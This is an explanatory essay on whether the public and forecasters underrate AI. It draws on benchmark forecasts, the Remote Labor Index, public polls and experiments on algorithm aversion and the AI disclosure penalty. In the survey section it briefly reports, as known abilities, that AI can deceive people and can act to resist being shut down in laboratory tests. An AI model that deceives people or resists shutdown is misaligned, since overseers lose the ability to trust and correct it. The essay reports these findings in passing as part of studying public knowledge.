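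As a LEAP panelist in 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, more than most of the panel did. The best score had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd blames the low forecasts on not committing to the faster trend that began in 2024 and on thinking about scores in percentage points. On a test where scores keep doubling, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

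Making this comparison before the end of 2026 exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. A prediction that AI will score 32 per cent by the end of the year can prove too low at any time before then, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. A count of errors in October will therefore include nearly all the underestimates but miss some of the overestimates. The early results from LEAP have the same bias. The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed and the benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament have less of it, because they had reached their closing dates. Forecasters clearly underestimated progress on the tournament questions, and the survey results were mixed.

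Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or national income by now. They also expected AI to assist with about 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7 per cent, a small error compared with those on mathematics.

### Radiologists and self-driving cars

Since 2015, the optimists have been most wrong when they predicted that AI would replace whole jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. According to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025 and were struggling to fill vacancies for radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times that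 year that his prediction had been too broad and that he had meant only the reading of images.

The main weakness of the forecast is that reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's work, alongside advising other doctors, talking to patients and carrying out procedures. Programs learned to detect particular diseases on particular kinds of scan, and some did it as well as specialists. But a hospital also needs something that handles every kind of scan, and a person who takes responsibility for the result. Anyone who advised students in 2016 to avoid radiology would have overrated how soon machines could do the whole job, even where they were right about machines reading scans.

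Self-driving cars have taken longer to arrive than Tesla and Lyft predicted. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in December 2015 that full autonomy was about two years away, and in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. None of these predictions came true. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and has expanded it city by city since.

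Self-driving cars arrived later than predicted. Driving well on an ordinary day turned out to be much easier than coping with everything that can happen on a road, and a mistake can kill somebody. Researchers had also been too hopeful, though less so than company founders. Those surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 and 2023 expected the work of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants to be automated later than those surveyed in 2016 had. Founders have a further reason to predict early success, since they need investors and staff to believe in it.

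The forecasts that AI exceeded were mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and software, where a computer or an expert can quickly check an answer. The forecasts it fell short of involved rare dangers, physical equipment or an entire occupation. Like the famous forecasts about chess, these cases don't show how often optimists are wrong.

### Practical work

People who doubt that benchmarks mean much can point to how models perform on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November 2026, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. METR found a similar weakness in judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests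 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about AI in their own research to put the 80 per cent horizon at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 inside Google. The figure for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, more than a hundred times as long.

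Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from an index of benchmark scores, not from a METR measurement. The figure is almost the same as METR's November figure for 50 per cent success, so it is probably much too high for 80 per cent. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold. With an 80 per cent horizon of five hours, the gap at OpenAI would be about 25-fold, which is still very large. Employees ask AI to work in huge, half-documented systems, often without saying exactly what they want, and some of the requests may be impossible. Naam has found a real difference between clean tasks and messy ones, but its size is uncertain.

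The best long-running measure of practical work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and product design. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

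The best agent still fails most of the time, which fits what Hong found. But the best agent's success rate rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, on work that nobody had simplified for a machine. In the autumn of 2025 it was accurate to say that AI could do almost none of a freelancer's paid projects, but anyone who still believes that a year later is underrating what machines can do.

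## Surveys of what the public knows, expects and fears

Most surveys about AI ask people how they feel about it. To find out whether people underrate its ability, pollsters have to ask what AI can already do and check the answers against the facts. The polling firm Bryson Gillette did this in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology.

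### A test of what AI can already do

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults. For each ability on a list, respondents said whether AI already had it, would have it within some number of years, or would never have it. They could also say they weren't sure. The firm scored each person out of 16. It classed 24 per cent of people as high scorers (at least 12 correct answers), 61 per cent as moderate (8 to 11) and 15 per cent as low.

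People rated "moderate" got between five and eight answers wrong, so the label is generous. Many respondents knew that AI could recommend films and produce correct translations. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to stop people from shutting it down. So much of the public underrated what AI could do, particularly its dangerous abilities. One likely reason is that people see recommendations and translations every day, but would learn about a program resisting shutdown only from news of laboratory tests.

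The scores depend on which answers the pollster counts as correct, and some of those choices are open to dispute. Bryson Gillette counted it as correct to say that AI cannot feel genuine emotions. Most researchers would agree, but no test can settle the matter. The word "deceive" is ambiguous. ELIZA misled some of its users in 1966 without intending anything, and a respondent who says that AI can't deceive people may only mean that it has no intentions. Correct answers also go out of date. In September 2025 it was right to say that AI could not run a successful company, but AI has since improved so much at freelance projects that a pollster would have to recheck such items every year.

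A low score doesn't always mean that someone underrates AI. People lose a point for thinking it can't translate, but they also lose one for thinking it has feelings, a belief that is an example of the ELIZA effect. Somebody who answered "already can" to everything would get all the existing abilities right and lose points only on the others. To measure underrating, a pollster would have to count the abilities people missed separately from those they imagined.

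### Knowledge and support for regulation

High scorers wanted tighter control of AI. Bryson Gillette asked about "expert-level AI", which it described as working independently and matching skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks. Among high scorers, 71 per cent thought that it should never be developed, or only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, compared with 58 per cent of moderate scorers and 45 per cent of low scorers. High scorers also saw more to gain, with 91 per cent calling the chance to cure diseases a good reason to develop it, compared with 68 per cent of low scorers.

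These figures don't show that learning about AI makes people cautious. High scorers were older, richer and better educated than low scorers, and the published comparisons don't adjust for these differences. The test may also have created some of the link, because people gained points for believing that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, and anyone who believes that has an obvious reason to want regulation. People who already worry about AI may also read more about its dangerous abilities.

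People who claimed to know a lot about AI had views closer to those of low scorers. Of those who said they had advanced or expert knowledge, 46 per cent supported unrestricted development. So did 39 per cent of daily users, the same share as among low scorers. Bryson Gillette gives no test scores for either group, so the survey doesn't show that they knew less than other people. They may like a technology they use, or earn their living from it.

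Another possible explanation is that some respondents agree with whatever they read, so they would both claim expertise and support unrestricted development. The answers from people working in AI are some evidence of this. Of these people, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development and even more supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

The Future of Life Institute has an interest in the results because it organised a public call for a ban on superintelligence. The poll came out alongside that call, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports. The Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), leads with the 73 per cent who want robust regulation and includes little about what the public knows. The questions therefore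 need careful reading, though the descriptions respondents saw gave arguments on both sides.

Other surveys suggest that hearing about AI, or using it, teaches people little about the field. In June 2025, 47 per cent of American adults told Pew Research Center (2025) that they had heard or read a lot about AI. A year later, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36 per cent said China, 12 per cent said the United States and 33 per cent were not sure. The strongest models at the time were American. People who used chatbots chose China exactly as often as people who didn't.

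### Tasks that seem to need feelings

Someone who has never tried a program on a task may judge whether it will succeed by what the task seems to require. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 whether an AI would need subjective experience to do each of 13 tasks as well as a skilled human. Subjective experience means perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. The table gives the share of each group who said each task required it.

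| Task | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Pass fair sentences as a judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a book that makes you empathise deeply with its characters | 56% | 34% |
| Make a film that moves you to tears and laughter | 51% | 30% |
| Compose music that evokes complex emotions in you | 46% | 27% |
| Teach | 38% | 23% |
| Develop an important scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
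| Make a blockbuster film | 27% | 19% |
| Write a bestselling novel | 26% | 16% |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 24% | 13% |

The public's median estimate of the chance that any AI then had subjective experience was 5 per cent. Someone who accepts that estimate and thinks good therapy requires subjective experience should conclude that no present AI can match a good therapist, even if they know nothing about how AI responds when people bring it their problems. Hofstadter reasoned similarly about chess in 1979.

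Dreksler and colleagues did not ask whether AI could do the tasks, so their figures can't show how many people draw this conclusion. Others may reason in the opposite direction. If they think that comforting someone as well as a therapist would requires feelings, and a chatbot comforts them that well, they may decide that it has feelings. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, found that Americans attributed a surprising degree of mind to AI in 2021 and more in 2023.

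Of the researchers invited, 6 per cent took part. The invitation did not mention consciousness, which makes it less likely that people with strong views on the subject selected themselves. Emotional language influenced the researchers too. About twice as many thought subjective experience was necessary for writing a book that makes readers empathise as thought it necessary for writing a bestseller, although many bestsellers also make readers empathise.

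### Why the same public can look slow or fast

Public forecasts of AI seem to contradict each other. Zhang (2019), from the Center for the Governance of AI, was one of the earliest large surveys. The Sentience Institute's later Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked about human-level AI, superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can handle most kinds of mental work. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports the median forecasts. The table compares these forecasts with those from the Future of Life Institute's poll and LEAP's public group.

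| Survey | Event | Public's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2019 | High-level machine intelligence | 54% chance within 10 years |
| AIMS, 2023 | AGI | Median of 2 years |
| AIMS, 2023 | Human-level AI | Median of 5 years |
| AIMS, 2023 | Superintelligence | Median of 5 years |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Expert-level AI | 49% expect it within 2 years |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superhuman AI | 49% expect it within 5 years |
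| LEAP, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Median of 2037 |

If the last two rows are both right, about half of Americans expect superhuman machines by 2030, but the typical American doesn't expect a machine that can reliably do a day's programming until 2037. Yet the poll's description of expert-level AI already included writing software for critical infrastructure. Different people answered the two surveys, but the gap is far too large for that alone to explain.

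People's forecasts probably depend largely on what the question asks them to imagine. "Superhuman AI" is familiar from films and headlines, and respondents can guess that it is close without working out what would have to happen first. A software task with a stated length and success rate makes them think about a particular job and how it might go wrong. This probably also explains why the public's forecasts in 2019 were earlier than researchers'. Zhang's respondents thought high-level machine intelligence slightly more likely than not by the end of the 2020s, while the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues had surveyed three years earlier gave even odds of machines outdoing people at every task by about 2061.

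Surveys also define AGI very differently. AIMS respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, so they must have taken "general" to mean something less than human. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition for LEAP is much stricter, requiring AGI to outdo nearly all professionals at desk work within a cost limit. The experts' median date of 2050 therefore can't be compared with the public's two years in AIMS. Someone who thinks today's chatbots are already "general" because they will discuss anything could give both answers without contradiction.

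The form of the question matters even when the definition stays the same, as it did in Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers. Dreksler and colleagues asked half of their public sample how likely AI with subjective experience was to exist by certain years, and the median answer for 2100 was 60 per cent. They asked the other half to name the year by which it would reach a certain likelihood, and the median year for 90 per cent was 2075. The second half therefore looked much more confident. They could not answer "never", although the public's median estimate of the chance that it would never happen was 25 per cent, and anyone who gives that estimate cannot consistently name a year for 90 per cent. Answers to the two versions agreed on when the event would become more likely than not, so the form of the question mostly affected the far end of the forecast.

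What people read before answering may also influence their answers. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, respondents first read that several large companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow it within months or even weeks. The first statement may have made expert-level AI seem closer. Few respondents thought superhuman AI would follow quickly, so the second statement had less effect than one might expect.

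Finally, pollsters reach different groups of people. In May 2024, only about 10 per cent of Dreksler and colleagues' sample, which came from an online platform where people take surveys for money, had never used a chatbot or image generator. Yet in August 2025, Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reported that only 51 per cent of American adults had ever used a chatbot. The inclusion of image generators in the earlier survey explains little of the difference. Both samples were meant to represent the country, but the online platform had balanced its sample by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, not by how comfortable people were with computers. LEAP's public group has a similar problem, because its members are unusually engaged. If anything, one would expect such people to forecast faster progress than the average American, which makes LEAP's slow forecasts more striking.

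### Fear and low estimates together

Americans have become wary of AI. In September 2026, 64 per cent of adults thought that AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought the pace too quick, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. This is a judgment about whether society can keep up, so a person who greatly underrates the pace of progress can still think it too fast for schools or employers to adjust.

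People can also fear AI because they think it is bad at things. When Civiqs asked Americans to explain in their own words why AI was unsafe, inaccurate information was among the main reasons they gave, along with malicious use and a lack of control and regulation. Somebody who thinks AI gets facts wrong has good reason to worry about a hospital relying on it.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found both attitudes among the 2,519 adults they surveyed in October 2025. Forty-nine per cent saw AI as a high risk to society. Only 22 per cent agreed that generative AI, which produces text and images, could make the right decisions without human supervision, and 26 per cent that it could distinguish true from false. Since 49 per cent saw a high risk and 78 per cent did not agree that AI could make the right decisions unsupervised, at least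 26 per cent of the sample must have held both views. Bryson Gillette's low scorers are another example, since 70 per cent of them were concerned about AI's long-term effects.

People who consider AI unreliable are not necessarily underrating it. In the same survey, 74 per cent knew that AI could be wrong even when it gave a definite answer, and 53 per cent had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real. But it would be a mistake to conclude from such errors that AI must also fail at harder tasks, because its abilities are as uneven as those of the crossword program Dr. Fill. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing the title of a book has found a real flaw, but can't reliably tell from it whether the chatbot can prove a theorem.

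Other people are afraid because they think AI is capable, or soon will be. Among Bryson Gillette's high scorers, 79 per cent thought the possibility of human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. Zhang's respondents, in a report published almost four years before ChatGPT, already expected high-level machine intelligence to do more harm than good. Because both high and low estimates of ability can lead to fear, a poll about fear is very weak evidence of whether the public underrates machines.

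Questions about benefits are similarly ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) compares what American adults and AI experts expect of AI over the next 20 years. Among experts, 84 per cent expect a positive effect on medical care and 61 per cent on school education, compared with 44 and 24 per cent of the public. The public may doubt that AI can diagnose or teach well, or may expect it to do both well and still make life worse, by replacing people or leaving children with nothing to practise.

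Some evidence supports the more pessimistic reading. Americans expect AI to have a strong and mostly negative effect on human abilities by 2035, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI can't do much. Elon University's *Poll* found that the public was considerably more negative than several hundred experts about what AI would do to curiosity, creativity and decision-making. Members of the public also said more often that they didn't know. A table that shows only optimists and pessimists leaves these people out, and some of them may have no estimate of AI's ability that could be wrong.

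### Other people's risk

People tend to think that AI is a greater threat to others than to themselves. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 49 per cent saw a high risk to society, 35 per cent to the average American and 24 per cent to themselves. But about a quarter expected AI to benefit them greatly, and slightly fewer expected it to benefit the average American greatly.

People can reasonably expect AI to harm society more than themselves, because it could damage elections or public debate without hurting a particular person much. They have less reason to expect it to harm them less than the average American, because people in a representative sample can't all face less risk than average. The percentages don't have to match exactly, since a small group might bear most of the risk, but the pattern looks like the optimism that leads most drivers to think they drive better than most others.

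The same optimism could affect what people expect at work. Stanford HAI reports that 64 per cent of American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. Experts are more divided, with 33 per cent expecting little change and 19 per cent expecting more jobs. A worker who agrees that jobs will disappear but feels safe in their own may be underrating AI. But they may know things about the job that an outsider doesn't, as radiologists did when Hinton predicted their replacement.

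To tell these cases apart, a pollster would need to ask workers which of their own tasks AI can already do, and then have AI try them. A general question about jobs can't do this, because people may answer it with AI's ability, what employers will pay for, or the state of the economy that month in mind.

### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans, and attitudes elsewhere can be very different. Stanford HAI compares how people in more than 30 countries responded in 2025 to eight statements about AI, on topics such as trust, excitement, nervousness and how well they think they understand it. Agreement and optimism were very high in Indonesia and China, but Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement. Indonesians had become more positive on several statements since 2024, while trust and excitement had fallen in some other countries.

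A separate comparison of workplaces found that workers' reported trust in AI and deliberate use of it were highest in India and Nigeria, and comparatively low in Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The comparison can't show whether trust leads people to use AI more or using it leads them to trust it.

The surveys asked people whether they understood AI but did not test them, so the differences between countries do not show which ones understand it best. In Bryson Gillette's American poll, which did include a test, 45 per cent of the people who did best claimed only a basic understanding. People in some countries also agree more readily with a pollster's statement, which would make the same opinion look more favourable there.

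Still, the differences are a reason not to treat American fear as the natural response to capable machines. Reactions to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol also differed between countries.

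## Experiments on how people judge machines

Surveys can show that people have a low opinion of machines, but they seldom show why. Experimenters have studied three possible reasons people underrate machines: they want to keep something special for humans, they draw the wrong lessons from machines' mistakes, and they have trouble imagining growth that keeps speeding up.

### Protecting what is human

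Larry Tesler thought people refuse to call a machine's achievement intelligence because they define humanity by its intelligence. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea in *The AI Effect* (2023), which reports five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted human attributes into those people thought AI shared, such as logic, memory and language, and those people thought only humans had, such as humour, beliefs and personality. They then had some participants read about advances in AI and others about trees, and asked both groups how essential each attribute was to being human.

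The people who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. In the last study, mentioning advances in AI was enough to raise these ratings. But participants did not rate logic or language as any less essential, as the two psychologists point out in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. This differs from the AI effect that Tesler and Pamela McCorduck described, in which people would stop seeing an ability as essential once a machine has it.

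The experiments therefore support only part of Tesler's explanation. Reminding people of AI makes them stress what machines seem to lack, but no participant judged whether a machine's achievement showed intelligence. Santoro and Monin also collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known, when few participants could have talked to a program that wrote fluently.

### The same work under another name

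Experimenters can test discounting more directly by showing everyone the same piece of work and changing only the name of its maker. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 such experiments with poems and stories, run between March 2023 and June 2024 with about 27,000 people. Telling participants that AI was involved lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

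ChatGPT had written the texts in the earlier experiments, so the label might only have drawn attention to mediocre writing. For the last experiment, the team used five prize-winning stories from competitions held between 2018 and 2022. Readers still rated them lower when told that an AI had written them, and by the same amount when told that a person had written them using AI. The team also tried giving the AI a name and a picture, or describing it as a tool that people use, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

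The penalty was smaller for a more practical kind of writing. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to rate three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half read that AI-powered marketing software had written the slogans, and half that a marketing professional had. The AI label lowered ratings of creativity and persuasiveness by about 0.09 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 3 per cent. This was 0.11 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. Among the Americans alone, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

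The label had a much larger effect on people's opinion of the author. After rating the slogans, participants said how much they trusted the software, or the professional, to write a good one. Trust was about 0.38 points lower for the software, roughly four times the drop in the ratings. This is close to a pure case of discounting, because people had just judged the software's slogans to be almost as good as the professional's. They may have had some reason to trust it less, since three slogans are a small sample and people know that professionals make a living from such work.

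Some experiments have found no clear penalty. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people one of two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude. Those who thought a human had written the story rated it 4.72 out of 7 on average, and those who knew an AI had written it rated it 4.52. The 4 per cent difference was not statistically significant, but it is close to the 6.2 per cent found in the much larger set of experiments. With about 80 readers in each group, the study is too small to contradict the others, since the true effect on ratings could be anywhere from 14 per cent lower to 5 per cent higher.

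People don't always act on their lower ratings. Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a story and asked how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to read the end. People who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they offered as much money and work as the others and spent as long reading. This was true even of the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more. In the slogan experiment, by contrast, the label did change what people did. About 26 per cent of all participants contributed a slogan of their own, and the label lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, mainly because of the Dutch participants.

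| Experiments | Work | People | Ratings with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Poems and stories | About 27,000 | 6.2% lower |
| Nikolova and colleagues | Health slogans | 3,628 | About 3% lower |
| Abel and Johnson | A short story | 654 | Lower |
| Todasco and Cesare | Very short stories | 254 | 4% lower, possibly by chance |

Researchers have found similar effects in art and music, but the effects vary with the setting. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found that knowing AI had helped to make a picture slightly changed how people perceived it and how much they enjoyed it, and moderately changed the meaning they found in it. The size of the bias depended on the viewers' age and the style of the art. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes an experiment in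 which listeners liked classical pieces less if they thought an AI had composed them, but this belief made no consistent difference for electronic music.

### Why the label matters

If people mark down AI's work to protect human distinctiveness, the bias should be strongest among those who care most about that distinctiveness. In 2023, Millet and colleagues found that the bias was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Nikolova and colleagues summarise the four experiments, which used music, paintings and posters.

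Two of the experiments by Raj and colleagues count against the explanation that people give lower ratings because they feel threatened by AI. Readers reported how threatened they felt and how authentic the writing seemed. Lower perceived authenticity accounted for the lower ratings, but feeling threatened did not. This evidence is not conclusive, because a reader who dislikes a text for any reason may then call it inauthentic. People may also be unaware of feeling threatened, or unwilling to admit it.

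People often value things for the work that went into them, which may be another reason they underrate what machines make. Readers in *Know Your Author* guessed that a human had spent about two and a half hours on a 200-word story, but that an AI had spent six minutes on the same text. Those who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more.

These explanations matter because they determine whether the lower rating is a mistake. Someone who enjoys a poem less because nobody lived through what it describes hasn't misjudged the machine's ability. But if people don't know who wrote a slogan urging them to drink more water, its author doesn't affect how well it persuades them, so rating it as less persuasive because a machine wrote it is a mistake. In the slogan experiment, that mistake was small.

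Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, claim to have found bias in how people judge AI's reasoning, which would be closer to underrating its ability. They gave Chinese students two passages on the same topic, one by Baidu's chatbot and one by a student, and asked how well each was argued. Most preferred the student's. But the texts were different, and the AI's contained invented evidence and lacked specific examples, so readers may have preferred the better one. Cun and colleagues did not vary how the passages were labelled, and about nine in ten students in the first part of the study recognised the AI's passage anyway.

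The study's second part linked students' ratings to their opinion of AI's logic, and concluded that opinions shape ratings. But in one of its tables, as labelled, the students who preferred the AI's text had a lower opinion of AI's logic. Either the labels are wrong or the students were biased in the opposite direction.

### When nobody says who made it

Most pictures and poems people come across online have no reliable label, so people guess who made them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. The blog's readers looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI, said which ones a human had made, and named their favourite. The median score was 60 per cent, while guessing would give 50.

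People thought a human had made their favourite picture 76.6 per cent of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures only 54.6 per cent of the time. The gap was about as large for favourites made by AI as for those made by humans. Even among the readers most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, at least a third of the readers wrongly believed that a human had made their favourite.

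Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Porter and Machery, in which 230 people rated ten poems and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one. For every extra point a reader gave a poem on a seven-point scale, the chance that they called it human rose by 11.5 percentage points. On average, readers rated the AI's poems higher than the human ones.

This habit could keep people's opinion of machines low even if labels didn't prejudice anyone. If people credit the AI pictures they love to humans, and recognise AI mainly in pictures they dislike, they will dislike most of the AI art they knowingly see. Their opinion of AI will then be too low, even though it fits everything they have noticed.

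The two data sets can't show which judgment comes first. People may reason that anything beautiful must be human, or they may enjoy a picture more once they have decided a human made it. The blog's readers named their favourite at the end of the test, so some may have chosen from the pictures they had already judged to be human. That can't explain the result for the poems, which people rated before guessing the author. The blog's readers are also an unusual group but, if anything, they probably know more about AI than most people.

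### After seeing a machine make a mistake

Algorithm aversion got its name from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. They asked people to predict how well business students would do, based on their applications, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions. People's error was 15 to 29 per cent higher than the model's for the students and nearly twice the model's for the states.

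Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a model's predictions or on a human's, usually their own. Some had first watched the model make predictions, including mistakes. In the first study, about a quarter of those who had watched it chose the model, compared with most of those who hadn't. Many people rejected the model even after watching it beat the human.

It is reasonable to think less of a model that turns out to be imperfect, but not to prefer a human who has just made bigger mistakes. One explanation is that people expect machines to be either perfect or broken, perhaps because of robot films, while they expect a person who gets something wrong to learn from it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that far more people chose the model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly.

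Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received some advice and guessed again. The advice was the same for everyone, but half of them thought it came from an algorithm and half thought it came from other people. The researchers measured its influence as

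weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when the same advice came from people. A weight of 0.45 means that a person who guesses 140 pounds and then hears 160 settles on 149.

The two papers can both be right, because they tested different situations. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake and could combine its advice with their own opinion, while Dietvorst's had to choose one or the other. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between it and their own judgment. The preference also disappeared among national security professionals, who became less accurate because they discounted all advice. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be confidence in one's own judgment.

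Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann also showed in 2019 that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than with tasks that seem to depend on measurement. They ran four online experiments with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000. Describing a task as more objective increased people's trust in algorithms to do it. Castelo and colleagues concluded that people wrongly believe algorithms lack the ability to do subjective tasks. The public expressed a similar view in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, that a therapist or a judge needs subjective experience.

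### What the combined results say

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. With an aversion of that size, a randomly chosen person judging a human is more favourable than a randomly chosen person judging an AI about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no aversion.

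The effect varies enormously around the average. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could lie almost anywhere between 1.2 standard deviations against AI and 0.8 in its favour. If such effects follow a bell curve, people would prefer AI in about a third of the situations researchers might study. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that resistance to AI is changing fast and often comes from how researchers set up their experiments.

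*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues, offers a rule for predicting whether people will prefer AI or a human for a task. They prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan reports that the team checked the rule against more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. For each study, coders rated how capable people would think AI was at the task and how much the task called for a personal approach, and the results fitted the rule.

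If the rule is right, much of what researchers call aversion results from underrating AI's ability and can't be the cause of it. A patient with no prejudice against machines may turn down an AI's diagnosis because they believe doctors are better at diagnosis. Experiments on preference don't show whether that belief is true. The rule also predicts that some aversion will remain however good AI becomes, because people will still want personal treatment for some things. The evidence is limited because the coders judged what people would think of AI's ability, and nobody asked the participants in the original studies.

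### If it is hard for people, it must be hard for AI

A person who can't add is unlikely to be good at calculus, so it makes sense to judge people by their silliest mistakes. Someone who judges AI the same way will underrate a capable system after one ridiculous answer, because AI's abilities are more uneven.

Raux and Dreyfuss found that people apply human ideas of difficulty to AI. When an AI failed at a task that humans find easy, participants lowered their estimate of its accuracy more than when it failed at a hard one. In a field experiment, people lost trust in a chatbot that gave parenting advice after answers that were no less useful than others but less like what a person would have said. Papenmeier and colleagues had also found that people judged a model less accurate when its errors were on tasks described as easy.

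A test with money at stake gave a different result. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 Americans watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, which is 30 cents for someone who expects the tool to succeed 60 per cent of the time.

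People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a separate questionnaire, failures on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more than failures on hard ones did. Silly mistakes may therefore affect what people say about AI more than how much they use it, at least when they have just seen a clear record of where it fails.

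The bids also cast doubt on the idea that people overreact to errors. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, they would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Four more failures should have lowered the bids by 20 cents but lowered them by only six. Participants may have bid low partly because they feared losing money or doubted they could write good instructions, which they now had to do themselves. But they seem to have begun with a low opinion of the tool and then learned too little from both its successes and its failures.

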